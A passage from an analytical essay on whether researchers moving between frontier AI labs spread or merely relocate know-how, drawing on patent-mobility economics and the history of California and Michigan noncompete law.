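A departing researcher could describe that bug to a rival, but the rival's software may never have had it. The saved models and test records that Hugging Face relied on heavily to find it would stay at the company. The habit of tracking down bugs stays useful for much longer than knowledge of a specific bug, which stops mattering once someone fixes it. OpenAI needed that habit too. A rare fault in a basic addition function caused errors during GPT-4.5's training that gave no obvious warning, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

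Judgment about what to try next is the closest of these skills to Polanyi's bedside diagnosis. No team can test every possible change, and Hugging Face warns that perfect experiments on irrelevant choices waste as much compute as careless ones on important choices. One person can take this judgment to another lab, and it should stay useful longer than any particular recipe, but it needs regular practice. Hugging Face thinks a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model once a year, so a researcher may lose some of this judgment at a lab with too little compute.

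A lot of know-how eventually becomes routine, as happened with the sapphire measurement. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Weights & Biases reports that after GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people than it first needed. A new hire's advantage is therefore mostly the know-how that has not yet become routine.

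Knowledge of failed experiments fits the diffusion view best, because both labs know the results after a researcher moves. Judgment fits the reallocation view better, because the old lab mostly loses it when the researcher leaves, unless colleagues have learned to judge in the same way. Saved models, datasets and monitoring tools stay at the old lab.

### How far ahead are insiders?

In May 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a rough estimate of how useful inside information is. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with the usual access to private information, and a crystal ball showing everything he would know some months in the future. His median guess was that a crystal ball looking 2.5 months ahead would be as useful as the access.

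He reached the number by weighing three areas rather than by calculation. He gave the most weight to safety work, including how labs train a model's character and respond to signs of trouble. Early knowledge of what new models can do came second. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release, but labs now release models much sooner after training them. Algorithms and model designs came last. The total was close to the median answer from the lab employees he had asked, and he said he would like someone to run a proper survey.

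Buck was asking what would help him make AI go well, so his 2.5 months does not estimate how much time a rival would save by hiring someone. He gives little weight to training settings because they seldom affect whether a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend, but a lab building a model needs good settings. He also doubts that secret data mixtures matter much, whereas Hugging Face says the biggest performance gains usually come from work on data. Both can be right because they are judging usefulness for different purposes.

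Buck's estimate also depends on his contacts. He already talks to lab researchers all the time, and some of them occasionally tell him things that seem to be important company secrets. An outsider without those contacts would gain more from a job at a lab. The estimate covers only the value of information and leaves out practice in using it, which the would-be laser builders needed.

### Do labs have much to hide?

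Buck makes a broader claim that does bear on building models. He doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce", mainly because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best proprietary ones despite being trained with less compute and worse data. He concedes in a footnote that many of these models probably owe a good deal to distillation. A distilled model can score well without its developers knowing how to train the stronger model it learned from, so the gap in know-how may be wider than the gap in scores.

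The labs seem to have something to protect, since Buck reports that they put some limits on what information each employee can see. They do this even though people can't build on results they don't know about. But the limits might be meant to protect product plans or the security of the models as well as training methods. They also seem loose. Buck estimates that being a technical employee still closes more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outsider knows and what the chief executive knows.

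When a lab limits what each team knows about the others' work, a rival should learn less from any single hire and have a reason to recruit from several teams at once. The mix of specialties among Meta's 2025 recruits fits that strategy, though a company rebuilding its whole research program would have wanted a similar mix anyway.

Buck also says that, as far as he knows, frontier labs have shared relatively little non-public information with each other. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published them. If researchers regularly took major secrets to new jobs, there should be more such cases, unless the secrets also became public quickly. But Buck is an outsider looking for information relevant to safety, and he could easily have missed a training trick that several labs share.

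### What else could high pay be buying?

Labs may pay experienced researchers highly for their judgment, so high pay is limited evidence that they bring secrets from a rival lab. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on compute for experiments, a researcher whose judgment helps it avoid wasting 2% of that saves it $100 million a year without revealing anything about a former employer. A lab may also pay for the colleagues who will follow a famous hire, or to keep that person away from a rival. Axios notes that one major departure can set off others, which gives labs another reason to pay people to stay.

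Labs could have few secrets and still pay researchers highly, because a single method that saves a few weeks could be very valuable in a race.

One way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare offers to people who have just left a rival with offers to equally skilled people who have been away from frontier labs for a year or two. If labs were paying mainly for secrets, they would offer much less to the people who had been away. Public reports of pay are too incomplete for that comparison, but the best-known deal, Google's rehiring of Noam Shazeer from his own startup, doesn't look like a purchase of another frontier lab's secrets.

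## Do firms in other industries learn from the people they hire from rivals?

Firms in other industries gain knowledge by hiring people who already have it, which economists call learning by hiring. Most of the evidence comes from industries that patent heavily, such as semiconductors. There is less evidence about what happens to the old employer, which would help decide between the diffusion and reallocation views.

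### How economists trace knowledge between employers

A patent names its inventors and owner, and it must cite the earlier patents it builds on. If an engineer appears on company A's patents and later on company B's, researchers infer that the engineer changed jobs, then check whether B has begun to cite A's patents more often. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) followed citations to important semiconductor patents and the careers of major patent holders. They found that engineers' moves between firms helped knowledge spread locally, especially in Silicon Valley.

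Patent citations are an imperfect record of learning. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, point out that some knowledge never leads to a patent, and that patent officers add some of the citations. They argue that these additions add noise to the results but not bias, since officers have no reason to add more after someone changes jobs. A move also appears in patent data only if the engineer patents something at the new firm, so studies that rely on these data miss recruits who patented nothing there.

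The bigger problem is that firms choose whom to hire. Suppose B decides to start making memory chips, a field in which A leads. B will probably hire some of A's memory engineers, and it will also cite A's memory patents, as it would have had to without those hires. The citations then look like a result of the hiring, but both came from the decision to make memory chips. Timing can also mislead. Harhoff, Heller and Momtaz (2024), in *Inventor Returns and Mobility*, found that inventors in Germany are more likely to move just before a patent filing than shortly after one. A burst of patents soon after a hire may therefore come from work that was already under way.

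### Do colleagues learn, or does the recruit do the work?

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the engineer's expertise was far from the new employer's, when the engineer worked outside the new employer's core technologies, and when the new employer relied less on its own past research. The last finding may be because firms with settled methods put new hires to work on those methods.

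A firm can use a recruit's knowledge without anyone else there learning it. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, tested this by counting how often hiring firms cited patents that their recruits had filed before moving. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change after an event with the change over the same period in a similar group without the event. This deals with part of the selection problem, because a firm already citing a recruit's work heavily would show little change.

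The hiring firms' use of their recruits' earlier inventions rose by about 202%, or 219% in the published version of *Recruiting for Ideas*, but the recruits themselves accounted for almost half of the increase. If a firm would have cited a group of recruits' old patents 100 times without hiring them, a 219% rise means it would cite them 319 times. The recruits' own new patents would supply roughly 100 of the 219 extra citations, and most of the rest would come from people who worked closely with them.

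Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues picked up the knowledge, but it persisted for a surprisingly long time. Inventors may keep citing their own old patents out of habit, so the figures could understate how much colleagues learned. Even so, a firm that loses a recruit after a year or two may lose much of the knowledge it hired them for.

### Do stars perform as well after they move?

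In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) studied star analysts at investment banks. Analysts' performance is easier to follow than researchers' because a trade magazine ranks analysts every year. Stars who changed banks did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest among those who moved alone or went to a less capable bank. Those who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years. Stars who joined a more capable bank, or who brought teammates with them, had no significant decline.

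Some of what looked like the stars' own talent therefore depended on their old bank and team. A move like this can leave the industry worse off, because the new employer gets less from the star than the old one did. But the rankings reflect investors' opinions, so some stars may have dropped because fewer investors dealt with their new bank, even if their analysis was as good as before.

Bringing teammates helps the recruit but can be especially harmful to the firm they leave. Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite research on Dutch accounting firms, which were less likely to survive after losing staff, particularly when groups left together for a nearby firm. Jumper's move to Anthropic, with two AlphaFold colleagues following, is the kind that should preserve a star's performance and hurt the old employer most.

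Evidence from large technology companies seems more favorable to movers. *A structural study of Big Tech firm-switching of inventors* (Sun and Kejriwal, 2023) examined 74,637 people who patented at Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta between 2010 and 2022, and identified 1,340 who had switched once between these companies. The switchers' patents had more impact after the move, judging by citations. About 81% of the switchers were in the top quarter of all inventors by number of co-inventors.

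These results are only correlations, so they can't show that the switchers would have done less by staying. The way Sun and Kejriwal identified moves also probably exaggerates how well connected switchers were. Inventors had to patent at two companies to count as switchers, which excludes anyone with a single patent and anyone who didn't patent after moving. Switchers also had two sets of colleagues to share patents with.

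### Does the old employer lose what the new one gains?

A better match between worker and employer could explain why the old employer loses less than the new one gains, but not why both file more patents after a move. If both file more, either the old employer learned something because of the move, or some other change raised patenting at both companies.

Denmark is a good place to test this because its official registers link workers to their employers, so studies can track people who change jobs even if they never patent. In *Labor Mobility and Patenting Activity* (2008), Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde matched these records to Danish firms' applications at the European Patent Office from 1999 to 2002. They counted anyone with a bachelor's or master's degree in a technical field as a research worker and compared those who had changed jobs with those who had stayed.

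Recruits from patenting firms contributed the most. At firms that had patented before 1999, each additional such recruit was associated with 0.0646 more patent applications a year, or 14% of the average. The percentage looks large because the average was only about one application every two years. A firm would need fifteen or sixteen such recruits for one extra application a year. Most important for the diffusion view, the combined patenting of the old and new employers also rose with mobility.

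In a later version with data up to 2004, *Labor Mobility, Social Network Effects, and Innovative Activity* (2011), Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde found that the old employer gained when a worker left for an innovative firm, and that the gain outweighed the disruption and lost knowledge. They suggested that this was because leavers stay in touch with their former colleagues. The published article, *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?* (2015), again found an increase in the two employers' total innovation.

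A post on the patent law blog Written Description, *labor mobility and patenting propensity* (2015), notes that the old employer's patenting grew only if the worker had joined a firm that patented a lot. This makes sense if the old employer is learning from the leaver's new colleagues, who must know something worth passing on. But the post gives two reasons to doubt this explanation. A research boom in some fields may lead firms there both to hire from one another and to patent more. It also seems unlikely that one departure could give the old employer access to a whole company's knowledge.

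The Danish study partly addresses both doubts. Its results held after allowing for growth in each industry and using mobility from earlier years. Patenting also grew along with citations between the two firms, as expected if knowledge was passing between them, although firms in the same field cite one another anyway. The evidence that the hiring firm gains is still stronger than the evidence that the former employer does.

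Braunerhjelm, Ding and Thulin reached a similar conclusion for Sweden in *Does Labour Mobility Foster Innovation?* (2015), which followed 21,662 firms from 2001 to 2008 and allowed for how much each had patented since 1987. Firms that hired research workers from patenting firms clearly patented more. Firms that lost workers to patenting firms saw only a weak gain at first and a somewhat larger one after two years. Those that lost workers to non-patenting firms did slightly worse at first.

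Braunerhjelm and colleagues argue that the delay shows that mobility causes innovation, not the reverse. The delay doesn't prove this, because a company that plans to expand its research may hire people years before it files the resulting patents. They also left out every firm founded during the study period, so their results may not apply to startups.

The two employers' combined patents can rise without the industry's total rising, if both are taking opportunities from a third company. More patents also don't necessarily mean better technology.

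### How knowledge flows back to the old employer

When a firm learns something by hiring an engineer, it is hard to tell whether the knowledge came from the engineer's skills or from the engineer's friends at the old company. Corredoira and Rosenkopf avoided this problem by studying the firm that lost the engineer. If that firm began using the new employer's knowledge, the engineer's skills could not be the reason, because they had left with the engineer.

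One study used about 42,000 patents from 154 semiconductor firms. For every pair of firms and every year from 1985 to 1995, it counted how often one firm's patents cited the other's and checked whether an inventor had moved between them in the preceding years. It also accounted for other links between the firms, such as alliances and hiring in the opposite direction. Firms that lost an inventor became more likely to cite the firm that had hired the person.

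Corredoira and Rosenkopf offer two explanations. Former colleagues may keep talking. As an executive at National Semiconductor put it, "We all know each other." Or the move may lead engineers at the old employer to notice the new one and read its patents, which they had ignored. Those patents are already public, so nobody has to reveal anything.

The effect was strong between distant firms and weaker between nearby ones. Nearby firms already have many ways of learning about each other, so one more personal connection adds less. The Swedish study also found that the old employer gained only when the worker moved to a patenting firm in another region. Neither result means that nearby firms learn less from each other overall.

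The citations show that the old employers used more of their rivals' knowledge, but not that they ended up better off. *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity* (Sharoni, 2023) measured what movers' collaborators produced after the movers left. Sharoni combined American patents with online career profiles for about 300,000 inventors from 1990 to 2022, and identified 49,902 who had relocated. He compared their collaborators with inventors whose own collaborators resembled the movers but had not relocated.

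After a collaborator moved away, the inventors left behind filed about 9% more patent applications a year than the comparison group, and citations to their work rose by almost 15%. The share with a collaborator in the mover's destination rose from 4.4% before the move to 19.6% afterward, when 11.3% had one there other than the mover. The gain in output appeared only among inventors who had no earlier collaborators in the destination, which suggests that new contacts caused it.

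Sharoni contrasts this with earlier research on scientists and inventors, who became less productive after a collaborator died unexpectedly. Both groups lost a colleague, but only those whose colleague had moved could stay in touch. The comparison suggests that losing a colleague lowers productivity and that continued contact can more than make up for it.

Sharoni studied moves between places, and some of the movers kept the same employer. An engineer who transfers from a company's Boston office to its Seattle office can discuss everything with the people back in Boston, but one who joins a competitor should not. The 9% gain may therefore be too high for moves between rivals.

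ESMT Berlin's *How mobility of R&D workers opens new avenues* reports that a scientist's move also makes a formal research partnership between the old and new employers more likely, partly because the scientist understands how people at both organizations think.

### What companies gain by hiring AI workers

In *AI Spillover is Different* (November 2025), Wang, Feng and Sun looked for knowledge spillovers from AI workers in particular. They studied companies across the economy that use AI, not frontier labs. They searched about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI terms, found about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced those workers' moves into 3,502 publicly traded American companies, a group that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

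Wang and colleagues calculated an "AI pool" for each company, which is the average share of staff working on AI at the firms it had hired AI workers from, weighted by the number hired from each. Suppose a bank hires three AI workers from a retailer where 2% of the staff work on AI, and one from a software firm where 10% do. Its pool is three quarters of 2% plus one quarter of 10%, or 4%. They then tested whether companies with a larger pool had higher sales than others with similar capital, materials and staff.

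They did, but only slightly. Doubling the pool went with about 0.35% more sales (an estimated coefficient of 0.005). Wang and colleagues describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger than those from other information technology, but that holds only relative to the number of workers involved, since AI staff were about 0.2% of the workforce and IT staff about 2%. When they accounted for the hiring of other IT workers, the AI coefficient fell to 0.002.

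Better-run companies may both sell more and attract people from employers with a lot of AI expertise, so Wang and colleagues used instruments, which are factors that should influence whom a company hires without affecting its sales in any other way. One was how strictly noncompetes were enforced in the states a company's recruits came from. The other was the average AI pool of the firms they came from. Both gave positive estimates, of 0.007 and 0.008.

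The instruments reduce the problem but don't remove it. Companies choose which states to recruit from, so the first instrument still partly reflects their own decisions. A boom in one industry could raise both the suppliers' hiring and the company's sales, which would undermine the second. The study also compares companies within an industry rather than each company with its own past, so lasting differences in management could still affect the results.

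Companies gained most when they hired from firms with flat hierarchies, and in a separate test they also gained from hiring from firms that ran many experiments. Wang and colleagues think such firms produce generalists who can adapt what they know to a new setting. But they measured flatness by dividing a firm's headcount by its number of management levels, and counted at most twelve levels. By this measure, a firm with 60,000 employees and twelve levels is far flatter than one with 100 employees and four, so the result may partly reflect a benefit of hiring from large companies.

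The study does not measure what the old employers lost, so an equal loss elsewhere could offset the extra sales. It is evidence that AI know-how is useful to the companies that hire for it, which would be true under both the diffusion and reallocation views.

### Which findings should apply to AI labs?

The findings about recruits and their close colleagues should carry over best to AI labs, because they fit what is known about tacit knowledge. A lab will probably learn most by hiring people whose skills it lacks, as Meta did in 2025 when it had no reasoning model. The knowledge should spread first to the people who work beside the recruit. Verma and Knight, who went back to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, could have passed on a few facts but probably little skill.

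The results for star analysts probably apply in part to AI researchers. Researchers depend on their lab's tools, data and compute even more than analysts depend on their bank, so a move to a lab with much less compute should hurt their work. A move between two rich labs may do little harm once they have learned the new systems. But scarce chips can hold researchers back in a way that few analysts experienced, so a researcher who gets more compute by moving could do much better than before.

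The gain to the old employer is the finding least likely to apply fully to AI labs. Semiconductor firms published their inventions in patents, so a firm that lost an engineer could read about the new employer's work. Frontier labs publish much less. The old employer could still learn some things through conversation, and Buck's account of lab employees who occasionally let secrets slip suggests that people do talk. But if researchers at different labs already talk a lot, one more friend at a rival adds little, as Corredoira and Rosenkopf found for firms that were close together.

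A single move should also matter less at a large lab. The average firm in the Swedish study had about seven people in research-related jobs, so one arrival or departure changed its research staff considerably. Frontier labs employ far more researchers, and one person can have contact with only a few of them.

Knowledge may also flow back too slowly to help the old employer. In Sweden the gain took about two years to become clear, and the effect Sharoni found took about three. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so a training method that takes two years to return may be obsolete by then, though better judgment about experiments could still help.

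Patent counts also leave out the cost of using an idea. A Danish firm could apply for a patent without building the product on a large scale, but a new training method doesn't help a frontier lab until it has the compute to test and use it.

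## Did California's refusal to enforce noncompetes help make Silicon Valley?

Silicon Valley is the usual example of a place where an industry flourished while its engineers moved freely between competitors. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about how much of that success came from California's refusal to enforce noncompetes. The same rule now applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### The California rule

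California's rule against enforcing noncompetes dates from its first civil code, in 1872, when the young state was trying to build one legal system out of Spanish, Mexican and English law. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, treats the rule's later usefulness to technology firms as a historical accident. The rule is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which voids any contract that keeps someone from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. For example, people who sell a business can agree not to compete with the buyer.

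Most other states enforce a noncompete if a court finds it reasonable in length, geographic area and the kind of work it covers. Engineers' noncompetes typically last one or two years, according to survey results reported in Marx and Fleming's *Non-compete Agreements*.

For a long time the California rule was less absolute than it sounds. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that a contract could bar someone from a narrow part of a profession. The California Supreme Court rejected that exception in 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*. The case concerned a tax manager whose contract barred him from serving certain clients for eighteen months after he left the accounting firm.

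California has also refused to enforce noncompetes signed in other states. In 1998 a California appeals court rejected one that an employee had signed with a Maryland company, under Maryland law, before joining a competitor in California. Since January 2024, California law has voided noncompetes wherever and whenever people signed them, and has allowed workers to sue an employer that tries to enforce one. A companion law required employers to tell current and recent staff that their noncompetes were void. Courts elsewhere may still apply their own state's law, so an engineer who leaves a Boston employer for one in San Francisco still runs some risk of being held to a noncompete.

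The 2008 decision and the 2024 laws came long after Silicon Valley had become dominant, so only the older, weaker version of the rule could have helped create it.

### From Shockley to Fairchild to Intel

In 1957 eight scientists and engineers left the transistor company that William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, had set up near Palo Alto. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor nearby, with money from a New York camera and instrument maker. They had learned to work with silicon at Shockley's company, and at Fairchild they used that knowledge to make chips that sold.

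People then left Fairchild in the same way. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, two of the original eight, founded Intel in 1968, and Gilson counts scores of companies with a founder who had worked at Fairchild. Noyce wrote in 1982 that the mobility of the industry's staff "quickly diffuses knowledge of new techniques in design, production, and marketing".

Fairchild gained less from the departures. Its researchers had worked out how to make a transistor's gate from silicon instead of metal, but Intel, which used the method in its early memory chips, benefited more from it than Fairchild did. Fairchild still had the method after Noyce and Moore left, so the know-how had spread, as the diffusion view predicts. But many of the people best able to use it had gone, and Fairchild lost its lead over the next decade.

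### Saxenian's culture and Gilson's law

AnnaLee Saxenian, in the book *Regional Advantage* (1994), compared Silicon Valley with the cluster of technology companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston. Route 128 started well ahead. In 1965 it had about three times as many technology workers as the Valley, but by 1975 the Valley had about 15% more. Saxenian's figures for semiconductor and electronic component workers, which Gilson reproduces, show the same reversal:

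| Year | Silicon Valley | Route 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 10,000 | 27,500 |
| 1970 | 28,500 | 19,500 |
| 1980 | 64,000 | 19,000 |

Saxenian credited the Valley's culture. During the 1970s, more than 35% of employees at its electronics firms left each year. One engineer told her that people could quit on Friday and start elsewhere on Monday without selling their house or moving their children to a new school. The firms were also specialized and bought parts from one another, so a startup with an idea could contract out nearly everything else. Companies on Route 128 tended to make their own components and expected long careers from their staff, and Saxenian wrote that leaving one for a startup was "virtually unheard of".

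The mixing of people and ideas across firms matters most when a product matures. Early on, firms cluster because much of the knowledge they need is tacit, but once production becomes routine they can move it somewhere cheaper. The region then needs a new product to replace the old one. Saxenian argued that this constant mixing let the Valley keep finding new products, while know-how on Route 128 stayed inside each company.

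Gilson accepted most of this but thought culture was an incomplete explanation because it didn't explain why the two cultures differed. The San Francisco Fed has made the same point, adding that firms everywhere, including in the Valley, try to stop valued employees from joining competitors. Gilson attributed the difference to the law. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not, so engineers in California could leave for competitors, and a culture of changing jobs developed as a result.

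Gilson argues that firms may not permit mobility voluntarily even when they all gain from it, because each wants to hire freely from its neighbors while keeping its own staff. Suppose a region has ten firms, and each firm that lets its people go loses 3 units of value and gives 1 unit to each of the other nine. If all ten do so, each gains 9 and loses 3, for a net gain of 6. A firm that restrains its own staff while the rest do not keeps the full 9, so every firm has a reason to use noncompetes. If all ten use them, none gains. A law that voids noncompetes prevents that outcome. But if each firm lost 10 units instead of 3 by letting its people go, the same law would leave every firm worse off.

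Early employers in the Valley behaved as Gilson's argument predicts. Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny* quotes Saxenian's observation that they took departing employees to court, got inconclusive or slow results, and came to accept high turnover as part of doing business. Near Boston, the computer maker Data General repeatedly sued competitors and former employees. The Valley's firms never entirely stopped suing either. In January 1997 the database company Informix sued eleven programmers the day after they left for its competitor Oracle. Oracle responded with an advertisement advising Informix to "hire programmers not lawyers".

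Gilson was more cautious than many who have since cited him. He warned that other regions might not be able to copy California's success by copying its law, and said each should weigh the benefits of knowledge spillovers against firms' weaker incentive to invent.

### Do Californians really change jobs more often?

Saxenian relied heavily on interviews, and people in any industry may exaggerate how often its workers change jobs. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) checked the rate of job changes with the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that shows who has changed employers since the month before. They compared college-educated men in the computer industry across the twenty largest metropolitan areas.

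Men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California, but about as often as those in the state's other computer clusters. This favors Gilson's legal explanation over Saxenian's cultural one, because Los Angeles and San Diego share the Valley's law but not necessarily its culture.

The result for other industries supports Gilson's argument less. Outside computing, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, even though section 16600 covers nearly every occupation. The law alone therefore doesn't make people move. Fallick and colleagues attribute the difference to how computers are built. Because the parts fit together through shared standards, many companies can try different designs for the same part, and workers can move to whichever company has the best one. Rebitzer's *In Silicon Valley Job Hopping Contributes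 to Innovation* says that constant movement makes sense only where the technology is uncertain enough to justify many experiments, including many that fail.

AI research involves a lot of that kind of uncertainty, but a frontier model is less modular than a personal computer. A lab can't easily buy a rival's pretraining method as a part and fit it into its own model, so the comparison with computing in the 1980s and 1990s holds only partly.

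Fallick and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that noncompete law explained the difference. Something else about California's computer industry might have raised turnover across the state.

### Michigan's accident

The ideal test would be a state that changed its law for reasons unrelated to jobs. Michigan did this by mistake. It had banned noncompetes since 1905, but the ban was one section of an antitrust statute, which the legislature repealed in March 1985 as part of a wider reform. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mentioned noncompetes. "We backed our way into it," a Michigan lawyer, Louis Rabaut, recalled. Law journals pointed out the change within months. In 1987 the legislature added the usual test of reasonableness but did not bring back the ban.

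*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents to track the job changes of 98,468 inventors. All had patented before the reform, either in Michigan or in ten other states that the researchers classed as not enforcing noncompetes. The study compared Michigan with those states using a difference-in-differences design, and adjusted for the car industry, whose ups and downs might otherwise have distorted Michigan's figures.

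Mobility among Michigan inventors outside the car industry fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. That estimate is from the 2008 manuscript, and the published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, also reports a fall. The fall was larger for inventors with company-specific skills and for those in narrow technical fields. A programmer can take general skills to an industry that the noncompete doesn't cover, but a speech recognition scientist will find most of the suitable jobs at competitors. Specialists in training large language models are in much the same position as the speech scientist.

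Some inventors left the state instead. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) compared emigration among 540,780 inventors before and after the reform. The risk that a Michigan inventor would leave for a state that didn't enforce noncompetes rose to 1.35 times its earlier level, while in the comparison states it fell to 0.68 times. The effect was stronger among inventors who collaborated more and whose patents had more impact. Marx and colleagues also describe an engineer in New York whose old employer threatened to sue when he accepted a job at a competing search company nearby. The new employer moved the job to its California office.

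According to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), technical workers who stayed in Michigan became more likely to switch industries after the reform. Those who switched seem to have earned less, probably because their old skills were worth less in the new job. Noncompetes can therefore leave know-how unused, as well as keep it from spreading.

### Barnett and Sichelman's objections

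In 2020, the law professors Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman published a long critique of both the Michigan research and the California story. They thought the evidence was too weak to justify a general ban on noncompetes, and preferred to let courts keep judging whether each contract is reasonable.

They pointed out that Michigan's 1985 reform did not revive old noncompetes. A clause in the new act preserved the earlier law for existing contracts, and the state's courts refused to enforce noncompetes from before the reform. The number of enforceable noncompetes should therefore have grown slowly, as people signed new ones. Yet the fall in relative mobility was strong for several years and then weakened.

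This is a serious problem for Marx and colleagues' 2015 article, which assumes that existing noncompetes became enforceable at once. Workers may respond to what they think a contract allows, and an inventor in 1986 may not have known that an old noncompete was still void. Of the people Marx interviewed who left their industry when they left their jobs, only one did so because of a legal threat. But the same ignorance would have kept people in their jobs before 1985 too, so it explains only part of the pattern. The later weakening is easier to explain. Rabaut, who said judges "got sick of noncompetes", rated Michigan's willingness to enforce them on a scale of 1 to 10 as 1 before the reform, 8 just after it and between 4 and 6 later.

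Barnett and Sichelman also objected that the effect was small. Mobility in Michigan rose after the reform, from 7.18% to 8.98%, but it rose more in the comparison states, from 7.95% to 10.80%. Those raw figures imply a relative fall of about 8%, compared with 19.8% in the adjusted estimate. Barnett and Sichelman calculated that the raw difference amounts to only 100 to 200 lost moves a year. The estimated rise in emigration to states that did not enforce noncompetes was only 20 to 25 inventors a year.

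Their last complaint about Michigan was that most of the ten comparison states did enforce reasonable noncompetes. This matters less for the study of moves within a state, which needs comparison states whose laws didn't change, whatever those laws were. It matters more for the study of emigration, which depends on knowing which destinations didn't enforce noncompetes. The comparison group also included California, where the computer industry's boom in the 1990s could have raised mobility for reasons unrelated to the law.

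The two professors argued that employers in California have always had other ways to keep employees. A company can award stock that employees lose if they leave early. Cisco, for instance, typically requires employees of the startups it buys to accept a new schedule for earning their shares. A company can also sue a competitor for patent infringement, claim ownership of inventions employees made while working there, or use trade secret law. In 2005 several Valley firms went further and began secretly agreeing not to hire from one another.

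These substitutes probably narrow the gap between California and other states, but they don't seem to close it. Computer workers in California changed jobs more often than those elsewhere, which we wouldn't expect if the substitutes worked as well as noncompetes. Companies in other states can also use most of the same substitutes alongside noncompetes. Marx and Fleming add that it is much easier to find out where a former employee works than what that person has told a new employer. This makes an agreement to keep secrets harder to enforce than a noncompete.

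Noncompetes also don't always stop a move, because the new employer can pay the old one to waive them. Nortel, a telecommunications company, paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive whom Nortel wanted as its CEO. Barnett and Sichelman regard such a payment as a transfer between companies that compensates the old employer for what it invested in the person. Paying is less practical for a startup with little money, and startups are central to Saxenian's account.

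### Was Boston really so different?

Barnett and Sichelman found plenty of movement on Route 128. Engineers from Digital Equipment Corporation, the region's leading computer maker, founded Data General in 1968, and engineers from Honeywell founded Prime four years later. An interview study of 22 Massachusetts computer firms found that half of their products came directly from technology the founders had worked on at previous employers. Massachusetts courts often narrowed noncompetes or refused to enforce them. So Saxenian's claim that leaving for a startup was almost unheard of looks exaggerated.

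They also offered other reasons for the Valley's lead. Boston's companies specialized in minicomputers, which they sold mainly to technical and industrial customers, while the Valley was strong in microprocessors, which could be used in almost any product. Cheap personal computers then destroyed much of the minicomputer business. In 1979 a change in federal rules allowed pension funds to invest in venture capital, and California's very large state pension funds tended to invest locally. Luck also played a part, since Fairchild might have been a Massachusetts firm if Shockley had set up his company near Boston.

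A defender of Gilson can accept all of this and still think the law mattered, because many regions have had a lucky start and Gilson was asking why the Valley kept finding new industries after its first ones matured. But Boston also recovered, even though Massachusetts still enforced noncompetes in 2015. That year, biotechnology firms in New England raised about $10.6 billion from outside investors, compared with $6.5 billion in the San Francisco Bay Area. Biotechnology firms can protect a drug with patents more easily than a software company can protect a way of working, so the two industries may need different rules.

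### What two regions can show

Silicon Valley and Route 128 differed in their products, investors and customers as well as their law, so comparing only these two regions can't isolate the law's effect. The timing is also weak evidence, because California's rule was already almost ninety years old in 1959, when Route 128 still employed nearly three times as many semiconductor workers as Silicon Valley. North Dakota also refuses to enforce noncompetes and has nothing like Silicon Valley. At most, the rule helped a region that already had universities, capital and a promising technology.

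The comparison is more useful for ruling out the claim that firms won't invest in research without enforceable noncompetes, because Silicon Valley's companies kept investing without them. The hold-up problem may have reduced their research, but it did not prevent them from building the world's leading technology cluster.

The Michigan evidence makes a moderately convincing case that enforceable noncompetes reduce mobility, at least among inventors, but it doesn't show that the extra mobility in California caused the Valley's growth. Part of that growth may also have been other states' loss. If productive inventors left Michigan for California to escape noncompetes, California gained people Michigan had trained, as the reallocation view would suggest if applied to states instead of companies. A nationwide ban would remove this advantage, because engineers could avoid noncompetes without moving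 to California, but any benefit from the faster spread of know-how would remain.

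## Does innovation rise or fall when noncompetes become easier to enforce?

Inventors usually produced fewer patents after their states made noncompetes easier to enforce. Two teams of economists found this by studying changes in law across the US, which provide far more evidence than Michigan alone. The result wasn't obvious in advance, because noncompetes can both help and hurt innovation.

Noncompetes ease the hold-up problem, which gives firms more reason to pay for research, but they also slow the movement of people and their know-how.

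Noncompetes may do harm in other ways too. Zhaozhao He, a finance researcher, explains in the University of New Hampshire's *Research cited by the FTC finds stricter enforcement lowers patent value* that people who can't use new skills elsewhere have less reason to work hard or be inventive. Chang, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Noncompete Enforceability on Productivity*, add that noncompetes can keep people in jobs that suit them badly. They consider the net effect on productivity unclear in theory, so they assembled manufacturing records for every state from 1987 to 2021 to estimate it. Output per worker can reflect improvements that nobody patents, but factories are at best a rough guide to research labs.

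### Court rulings as natural experiments

To measure how noncompetes affect innovation, economists look for rule changes that no firm chose, many of which come from state courts. Comparing firms that use noncompetes with firms that don't would be misleading, because the most innovative firms may have the most to protect and so use noncompetes more.

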